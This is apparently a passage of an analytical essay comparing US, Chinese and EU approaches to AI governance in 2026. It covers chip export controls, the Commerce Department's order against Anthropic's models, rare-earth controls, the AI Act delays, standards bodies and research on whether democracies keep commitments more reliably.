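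The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers must certify that exports won't delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales to American customers. For example, if Nvidia shipped 600,000 H200s within the United States, it could send up to 300,000 to China, or a third of the combined total.

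The rule's opening summary of conditions mentions no payment, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government instead imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Nvidia's chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff applies when they arrive. The testing therefore confirms that the chips are within the limits and also lets Washington collect its share.

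The condition about American orders also has two purposes. BIS says it wants to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's, which is a reasonable security aim. The condition also gives American AI companies priority access to scarce chips, as a government seeking commercial advantage would want.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened export controls on the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips, and neither do American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department gave security reasons, including the country's help against Iran, but also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. So by the department's own account, commercial considerations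 helped determine who could buy the chips.

The rule also promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. The investment raises the possibility that an American policy was serving a few people rather than the country, though it doesn't prove that MGX bought favourable treatment. Critics routinely raise the same possibility about policies made in Beijing.

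### The rules in late 2026

Washington has tightened the controls again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the new rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier. The new rule mainly targets remote access, because a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could still rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre.

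Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

These are the main requirements for advanced AI chips:

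| Sale | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| H200s and comparable or weaker chips, from the US to China | A licence, with case-by-case review |
| More powerful chips to China | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | A licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the US |
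| Chips for a data centre above the remote-access limit, in any country | A licence |
| Chips to the Emirati government or approved companies | No licence, under the July 2026 rule |

Closing the remote-access loophole makes sense for security, because a ban on shipping chips achieves little if the companies it targets can still use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this reason.

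There was also political pressure to act. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials would have supported it whether they wanted to look tough or were worried about the Chinese army.

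The exemption for American companies seems to go further than the rule's stated aim requires. An Indonesian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Jakarta can import without one. BIS could argue that American companies are easier to supervise, and exporters do have to report sales to them. But the stated aim is to prevent Chinese access, and exempting any company that passed a strict audit would do that too.

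### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which probably explains the order's scope.

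Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards (Cody, 2026). Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

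The security concern was real. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that the order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. But the article calls the decision arbitrary, because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous. The order also didn't fit the danger very well, because an American criminal could have exploited a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order by its terms did not restrict Americans' access.

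The administration also had a grudge against Anthropic, which it had been fighting in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". *Transformer* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is some evidence that the government wasn't just pursuing a vendetta. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. OpenAI was on better terms with Washington, so hostility can't easily explain the delay. The delay does fit a wider effort to control the release of powerful models, although asking OpenAI to limit a release is gentler than ordering another company to withdraw its products.

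An executive order of 2 June had promised that the government's framework for reviewing new models would be voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies can hardly treat it as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His main objection is that no public rules limit the president's discretion.

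The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, lists basic matters that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to US allies because the unpublished framework may determine their access to American AI.

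In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His remark doesn't reveal why the Commerce Department acted in June, but it shows that a law meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries can also become a way to discipline companies at home.

### China's controls on rare earths

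Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and electronics. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, which gives it the kind of leverage over magnets that the United States has over AI chips.

Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. On 9 October it announced much broader controls, which added five more elements and covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this coverage of foreign-made products to that of the US chip rules. The October measures also called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military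 uses.

Chinese officials cited national security, and missiles do contain these magnets. But the timing suggests retaliation. The April controls followed the tariffs, and the October expansion came ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms.

Both governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade negotiation, although each had defended its own as necessary for national security. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused its October controls for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. In the same month, BIS suspended the ownership rule for a year, according to its notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). China has since extended its pause to 10 January 2027.

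The controls that the two governments refused to give up are better evidence of what they consider essential. China has also paused a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that Beijing kept a separate ban on exporting goods with military uses to American military users. Washington has kept its presumption of denial for chips more powerful than the H200. These remaining restrictions fit a security motive better than the paused ones do. The April 2025 licences also remain in force, though, and they give Beijing some power over foreign car factories as well as missile factories.

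The cost of export controls is even weaker evidence of China's motives than of America's. Chinese refiners lose sales when Beijing withholds a licence, but their foreign customers have few other suppliers and may pay more for what they can get. An American chipmaker that loses a Chinese customer may lose it permanently to Huawei. China could therefore bear the cost of using its controls fairly freely, whatever their purpose. That may change as other countries open mines and refineries.

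Neither China's export controls nor America's do much to constrain the government that imposed them. China's commerce ministry extended the October pause in a short statement without details, and BIS abandoned the diffusion rule by press release.

### How comparable are they?

US and Chinese export controls are closely alike in the ways that matter most to other countries. Both governments control something the rest of the world needs, justify restrictions by national security, apply them to goods made abroad and decide individual cases in private. Both have bargained with controls they called essential. In October 2025 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, condemned China's new rules as a power grab over global supply chains, though they used much the same legal technique as the US chip rules. Guo's complaint about economic coercion in November 2026 was similarly inconsistent, because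 China uses such controls too.

There is also a serious case that the American controls deserve more trust. The 2022 rules targeted chips with a clear connection to military AI. Washington didn't impose them in response to tariffs or offer to lift them in return for trade concessions. The rules also cost American suppliers a lot of money that was hard to recover. China's April licensing requirements covered materials with many civilian uses and came two days after a trade dispute escalated, which makes economic pressure the more likely explanation.

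That case is convincing for the controls of 2022, but less so for US policy since August 2025, when Washington began to sell permission to export. Beijing's main controls mostly followed American measures, so a defender of China could call them retaliation. But retaliation can be excessive, and China's controls also delayed magnets for European carmakers, which had no part in the original dispute.

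A government that protects its own population from attack is acting for its own advantage, as any government should, so an export control can be a security measure and still be self-interested. A better test is whether other countries have good reason to accept the control. They have more reason if the danger is serious, the control reduces it, and the control harms bystanders no more than necessary. The government should also be willing to accept a similar restriction from others.

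By this standard, it is reasonable for the United States to withhold its best chips from the Chinese army and for China to withhold gallium from American weapons makers. Neither country would supply the other's missiles if their positions were reversed. A 25% charge on H200s and an exemption that favours American cloud companies over Indonesian ones are much harder to defend. So is making car manufacturers wait for magnets in order to win a tariff dispute.

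China's pauses run out in January 2027, which will provide another test. If Beijing brings the October controls back because the trade talks have failed, and the military risk hasn't changed, it will be hard to see them as anything but leverage. The same would be true of Washington's remote-access rule if American negotiators offered to relax it in exchange for rare earths.

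## Who benefits from European rules and international technical standards?

The EU's influence comes from its 450 million consumers. Foreign companies have to follow EU rules to sell to them, and some then find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. The EU can't exert much pressure by refusing to sell its own technology because, apart from Dutch chip-making machines, it has little AI technology that other countries can't do without.

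### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. In *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), she describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. The EU sets a rule for its own market that is stricter than the rules elsewhere.
2. Foreign companies comply because they don't want to lose their European customers. Moving their offices wouldn't help, since the rule depends on where the customers are.
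3. Some companies sell the compliant version everywhere, because that costs less than maintaining two versions. This is the de facto effect.
4. Having paid to comply, these exporters lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on competitors that sell only at home. If a government agrees, the effect becomes de jure, meaning a matter of law.

The process can easily stop at the third step. Suppose a second, laxer version of a product would cost €3 million a year to maintain, while selling the strict version outside Europe would lose the company €1 million a year. The company would sell the strict version everywhere, but if the laxer version cost only €200,000 a year to maintain, it would keep both. Software companies can often maintain two versions cheaply by switching features on and off according to the user's location.

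*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, expected only some of the rules to spread beyond the EU. It estimated that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would count as high-risk. Medical devices and some systems for managing workers were likely to follow EU rules worldwide, because their developers would otherwise have to split the design early and maintain two sets of technology. Credit scoring and government systems were less likely to, since they already differ from country to country.

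So far the AI Act has had less visible influence on AI companies than the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. This comparison slightly favors the GDPR, because a privacy policy is the obvious place to look for the influence of a privacy law, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems hadn't started when the study came out.

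When EU rules spread, countries that had no vote on them bear some of the cost. Guatemalan companies may need to invest heavily in technology and staff to sell AI products in Europe, and might press their own government to copy the rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns that this could amount to "regulatory imperialism". But a Guatemalan company can avoid the EU's rules by selling elsewhere, which is easier than finding a substitute for an Nvidia chip. Bradford writes that some developing countries welcome the Brussels effect because it gives their consumers safer products without the expense of a large regulator.

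### Influence without a plan to dominate

Bradford rejects the charge of imperialism. She argues that the EU wrote its rules mainly to build a single market among its members, and to reassure Europeans that freer trade wouldn't weaken consumer and environmental protection. She sees the EU's influence abroad as largely a by-product. The same reasoning could explain the AI Act, since 27 different national AI laws would obstruct trade within Europe even if they had no effect outside it.

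Bradford defines the Brussels effect as the external impact of rules that the EU would have adopted anyway. If she is right, the hope of influence abroad doesn't explain why the EU made them.

Bradford's argument fits the older rules better than the AI Act. She concedes that officials who know about the effect can win over reluctant European companies by pointing out that foreign competitors will face the same costs. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year after Bradford published a book on the effect, so its officials almost certainly knew about it. *Recital 8* in the Act's preamble also supports the goal of "being a global leader" in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI, and *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) finds the same international ambition in the range of products and places that the Act covers.

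So the EU did want influence abroad. That doesn't make the Act a plan to dominate other countries, because a government can hope that others will copy a rule it would have wanted at home anyway.

### Rights, markets and the burden on European firms

The stated motives for the AI Act are mixed. According to *Recital 1*, the Act is meant to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

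The market's place at the top of this list is weak evidence of the EU's priorities. Because the EU can harmonise rules for its market but has no general power to pass laws on human rights, its lawyers have to present a law like this one as a market measure even if its supporters care mostly about rights.

The EU's broader digital strategy combined the same two aims. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission promised both an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". MacCarthy and Propp (2025) write in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* that the EU spent a decade legislating in the firm belief that comprehensive, stable rules would encourage growth and innovation in Europe.

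The Act's burden on European companies is some evidence against a purely protectionist motive. A German company that sells software for screening job applicants has the same duties as an American one. Bradford similarly argues that many EU rules are costly to foreigners but don't discriminate against them. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models still fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, because Europe has few developers of the most capable ones.

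The burden of regulation is weaker evidence that the EU was willing to make sacrifices for human rights, because a sacrifice shows sincerity only if whoever makes it expects a loss. If European officials believed that regulation would bring growth, they may have thought they were giving up very little. Their sincerity was easier to judge once they began to doubt that regulation would bring growth.

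### The delays of 2026

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws, including the AI Act. The part on AI is now law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

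Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and that those for high-risk AI inside other products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments also widen some exemptions for smaller companies and ban explicit deepfakes, but *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the risk-based approach remains. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws was still going through the legislative process in July, after disagreement over its content delayed a vote.

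The Commission's main explanation for the delay was practical. The summary on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, cites late appointments of national authorities and a lack of technical standards, both of which would have made compliance more expensive. This is a good reason for some delay, because companies would otherwise have had to meet legal requirements before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance.

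But the economy was clearly a reason too. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) describes the package as a response to calls for faster productivity growth. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that lack of readiness wasn't the only cause of the delay, and cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed it after large technology companies pushed back.

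American pressure may also have contributed. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms. But his demands mostly concerned two other laws, on digital markets and online platforms, which the omnibus did not change. The Commission also opened three investigations into cloud services under the digital markets law the day before it published its omnibus proposal. It is therefore hard to describe the omnibus as simply a concession to Washington.

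The delays count against the view that the EU designed the AI Act to hurt American competitors. Yandle's bootlegger would want to keep a rule that imposes costs on its rivals, but the EU postponed the rules for American and European companies alike. The delays also show that the EU's commitment to protecting rights has limits. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will have less protection than the EU originally promised, partly because officials wanted to reduce costs for business.

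The EU can't change its rules as easily as Washington can change its chip controls. The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to postpone the duties, and getting it took about eight months. The next deadline will give a clearer indication of the EU's motives, because if the technical standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, it won't be able to blame missing standards.

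### The Council of Europe convention

The EU has also promoted its approach by treaty. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will generally rely on its market for goods it imports, and negotiate treaties about goods it exports. Since Europe imports much of its advanced AI, a treaty is slightly surprising. But she allows exceptions when the EU sees a moral cause, such as human rights, or wants to lock in its standards before its market loses importance. Both may apply here. When the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated by writing that the EU's AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported.

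The EU was one of many participants in writing the Council of Europe's AI convention. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists the Council's member states, the EU, and eleven other states, among them the United States, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and Peru. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, companies and international organisations also took part, but China did not.

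The governments negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty disagreed most about whether it should cover private companies. In January 2024, the talks stalled because the United States wanted to limit the obligations to public bodies and let each country opt its companies in. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom joined it in threatening not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The EU wanted the treaty to match its AI Act as closely as possible, as the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* explains. Each position suited the side that held it, since the United States has the largest AI companies and the EU had already decided to regulate companies at home. Washington may also have worried that the Senate would reject a treaty that imposed duties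 on companies.

The final text, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces, is a compromise:

- **Public authorities.** Governments must apply the convention to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf.
- **Other companies.** Governments must "address" the risks, but they can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". They can change their choice at any time.
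- **National security.** Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law.
- **Defence.** The convention doesn't cover it.

The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the different treatment of private companies a "significant loophole". The national security exemption is at least as important, because security agencies have some of the strongest reasons to use AI for surveillance. So critics of China can't cite the convention as evidence that Western governments have accepted new limits on AI in their intelligence services, though existing human rights law still applies to those services. WAICO's agreement has a comparable gap, since it covers only civilian AI.

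The convention isn't in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. By the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. That ratification doesn't count towards the three because the EU isn't a Council of Europe member state. Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory, although *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also helped draft the convention.

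Ratifying the convention required very little of the EU, which declared that it would meet its obligations concerning private companies through its existing AI Act. Less than two months later, it adopted the omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's main duties. Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

The convention also does little about the most capable AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that it creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose AI. It requires governments to report, within two years of joining, on what they have done, which could embarrass those that do nothing. But it doesn't yet bind anyone, and will leave its sponsors considerable freedom once it does.

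### How committees write technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product or process should work. Standards matter a great deal to the AI Act. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that since the 1980s, EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left much of the detail to standards. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and a standard can specify how to test this.

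The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft them. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk.

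The worldwide process is similar. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, called SC 42:

1. A national standards body or another authorised group proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and enough of them offer experts.
2. The experts write a draft and try to reach consensus.
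3. National bodies comment and vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. The experts deal with the comments. There may be another vote before publication.

If only 30 participating countries voted, a draft with 22 votes in favour and 8 against would fail despite having 73% support, because more than a quarter of the votes were against it. China and the United States have one vote each, while EU countries would have 27 if all of them took part.

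Votes matter less than they seem to, though, because countries mostly vote on text that company experts have written. If two companies test their recruitment software for bias in different ways and the committee adopts the first company's method, that company has to change nothing, while the second must rebuild its tests and may have to pay for a licence if its rival has patented the method. The first company's expert may honestly believe its method is better, having spent years working on it.

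In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The company representatives included employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

The group has an obvious interest in finding corporate influence, and its headcount doesn't show how votes are distributed. A committee that writes engineering tests also needs engineers, most of whom work for companies. But JTC 21 also makes choices that aren't purely technical, such as how to manage the risk of discrimination, and the people at risk have few representatives there. The count also complicates the idea that Europe is using the AI Act against American companies, because those companies are helping to write its details.

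The EU has tried to limit foreign influence over its standards. Since 2022, only national standards bodies from the EU and other European Economic Area countries can take the key decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. The change mainly affected ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies, including American and Chinese ones, vote directly. The EU defended the change as protecting European values and interests, much the same mixture of motives that critics see in China.

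### Chinese companies in standards bodies

China's government openly wants more influence over international standards. Its 2021 national plan for standardisation called for Chinese experts to participate more in ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Some local governments pay companies up to 1 million yuan for helping to write an international standard. The national plan also aimed to adopt at least 85% of international standards as Chinese standards by 2025. That target is some evidence against the view that China only wants to replace the existing system, though China could be seeking influence over the system while adopting the standards it produces.

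Chinese proposals to the ITU on facial recognition have caused the most alarm. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and attendance checks on employees. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. The newspaper also reported that experts in human rights and data protection were largely absent from the meetings.

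It is hard to tell from this how much Beijing directed the companies. China Telecom is state-owned, so state direction is plausible. But Dahua makes surveillance cameras and would profit from a standard that matched its products even if no official had asked for one. Microsoft has a similar commercial reason to send people to JTC 21. Local rewards are a form of state support, but they also encourage companies to submit proposals for the money, so a large number of Chinese proposals isn't good evidence of a national strategy.

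The claim that the state directs Chinese companies would be more convincing if they acted against their own commercial interests to support a government position, or regularly voted together when their interests differed. The evidence that they do is mostly anecdotal. ISO ballots don't show how individual companies vote, because each country has one vote. In 3GPP, the group of standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks, companies vote individually, but they settle most questions by consensus. In a vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. Chinese companies with 30% of the votes could therefore block a proposal by voting together, but they would need many foreign allies to pass one.

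The best-known case involves Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. In 2016, 3GPP was choosing methods for correcting errors in 5G signals. Huawei favoured one called polar codes, while Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, favoured another. Lenovo first supported Qualcomm's preferred method, then supported polar codes in a later decision about a different part of the signal. 3GPP adopted both methods. In 2018, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of betraying its country. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company's record and called on Chinese companies to stand together.

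Lenovo's first choice shows that Chinese companies didn't always vote as a bloc. The reaction two years later suggests that they may now find it harder to vote against a national champion, even without an order from Beijing.

Nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests an expert represents. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. The institute nominated Wael William Diab, who then worked for Huawei, as the committee's first chair.

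## Does regime type justify suspecting China more?

An expert's nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests the expert serves, but the kind of government behind an initiative might still be a good guide to how far others should trust it. A critic could concede that Beijing and Washington are equally self-interested and argue as follows:

1. Elected leaders face courts, legislatures and voters who can obstruct or punish them, and China's leaders don't.
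2. These checks raise the price of breaking an international commitment.
3. Governments that would pay more for breaking their commitments are more likely to keep them.
4. Therefore a democracy's commitments deserve more trust than similar commitments from China.

The symmetry objection doesn't weaken this argument. The argument depends on what happens to selfish leaders who break their word, so it would work even if every government were selfish. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, other things being equal, so the debate is mostly about the first two premises.

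### How a broken commitment can cost a leader

An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for backing out of a public commitment. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Bluffing therefore becomes riskier over time, and a leader who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. Fearon expected audience costs to be higher in democracies, which should therefore back down less often and signal their intentions more credibly.

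A simple version of the idea applies to promises as well as threats. Suppose a leader would gain *g* by breaking a promise, has a probability *p* of losing office for it, and would lose *L* if that happened. A purely selfish leader keeps the promise only if

*p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose breaking a promise is worth 4 to any leader. If breaking it gives an elected president a 30% chance of losing an office worth 20, his expected loss is 6, so he keeps it. A dictator with a 5% chance of losing the same office has an expected loss of 1, so he breaks it. But a dictator who loses office may go to prison, while a president usually returns to private life. If the dictator would lose 100 instead of 20, his expected loss rises to 5 and he keeps the promise too.

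Fearon's model is about threats, whereas AI governance consists mainly of promises to foreigners, and the public may react to those very differently. Audience costs protect a foreign partner only if voters at home want the promise kept. Voters might feel humiliated if their president backed down from a military ultimatum, but if the president stopped helping Kenya buy AI chips, most of them wouldn't notice and some would approve.

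Audience costs are hard to find even in the military crises since 1945. Leaders avoid threats that would leave them no way out, and citizens seem to care more about whether they like a policy than whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

### Autocrats who have an audience

Premise 1 is also too simple about autocracies. Even without elections, a leader faces audience costs if some group at home can act together to punish a retreat, if that group thinks worse of a leader who retreats than of one who never made the commitment, and if foreigners can see the danger the leader is in. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964, once they were sure of the KGB's support. Nearly all of them kept their own posts, so they had little to lose from his fall.

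Military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fit this account fairly well. When a democracy started a dispute, its target had about a 27% chance of responding with military action, after allowing for factors such as relative power and distance. The figure was about the same for single-party states, which suggests that targets took them as seriously as democracies. The chance was 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies and 48% for personalist regimes, where one leader controls the security services and access to high office.

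China's place on this scale has probably changed. For most of the period between Mao's death and Xi's rise, senior Party figures shared power and could restrain the top leader. Xi has since removed the two-term limit on the presidency, taken a third term as Party leader and purged several of the country's most senior generals. If China is now closer to a personalist regime, its leader has less to fear from breaking a promise. That supports the critic's conclusion about China today, but the reason is Xi's personal power. The lack of elections can't fully explain it, since China had none under his predecessors either.

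These figures are weak evidence, though, because a target may have many reasons for not fighting back. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the data most often used to show that democracies make more effective threats and found few successful democratic threats in it. The data therefore gave only weak support for a democratic advantage. Their criticism probably weakens the favourable finding about single-party states too, since that finding comes from the same kind of data.

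### The record on alliances

Military alliances are a better comparison for AI agreements, because an alliance is a promise to a partner. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) reports that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies were more likely to violate them, as the critic would expect, but so were major powers, which Leeds argues also face lighter consequences for breaking agreements. Since China is both a non-democracy and a major power, the findings suggest that it is less reliable than the United States, which is in turn less reliable than a small democracy such as Denmark.

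Leeds also found that states often broke their commitments after a change in their power or in how they made policy. China has changed in both ways. It is far more powerful than when it made many of its older commitments, and fewer people now make its decisions.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how changes of leader affected two-country alliances from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader drew support from different groups in society, such as when a party of industrial workers replaced a party of business owners, non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance before its agreed date. Such changes made no difference in democracies. This weakens the objection that democracies are hard to trust because they keep changing their leaders.

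This is good evidence that democratic institutions can hold a policy steady. It is less clearly evidence against China, where this kind of change is rare because one party has governed since 1949. A comparison of democracies with China should consider how often each goes through such changes, as well as how steady its policies stay when it does.

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) dispute the inference that democracies are more reliable because their alliances last longer. Governments sign formal treaties partly to make their promises more believable, and those whose promises are least believable have the most to gain from signing. Democracies may therefore form lasting alliances because their informal assurances are worth less.

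Geography could also explain part of democracies' record as allies. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) points out that democracies cluster in places such as Western Europe, which have settled most of their territorial disputes. Their allies seldom call on them to fight, so they have fewer chances to break a promise. After accounting for how dangerous each alliance's surroundings are, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are no more reliable than other regimes. One of their examples is France, which abandoned its ally and fellow democracy Czechoslovakia in 1938.

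This dispute is unresolved. The studies leave room for a modest democratic advantage, but it would matter less than the terms of a particular agreement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that democracies keep 80% of their commitments and other governments keep 70%, which are odds of 4 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1. Now suppose that a Chinese agreement allows outside inspection, and that such clauses are twice as common in agreements that governments keep as in those they break. The odds that China keeps the agreement double to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%, so it would deserve slightly more trust than a democratic agreement about which nothing else was known. A prospective member of WAICO or Pax Silica can read the terms, so it never has to rely on regime type alone.

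### American commitments on AI

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work on alliances to economic sanctions, trade and votes in the UN General Assembly. Democracies were at least as consistent as other states, and often more so, after a new leader with different supporters took over. The exception was trade, where democracies were also more likely to change course.

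Mattes explained this consistency in an interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023). Democratic leaders need many supporters, so two successive leaders probably share some of them and want some of the same policies. Legislatures, courts and officials also obstruct leaders who want to change policy. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States stayed in NATO despite his complaints, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. He changed trade policy much more, and he withdrew the United States from the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal.

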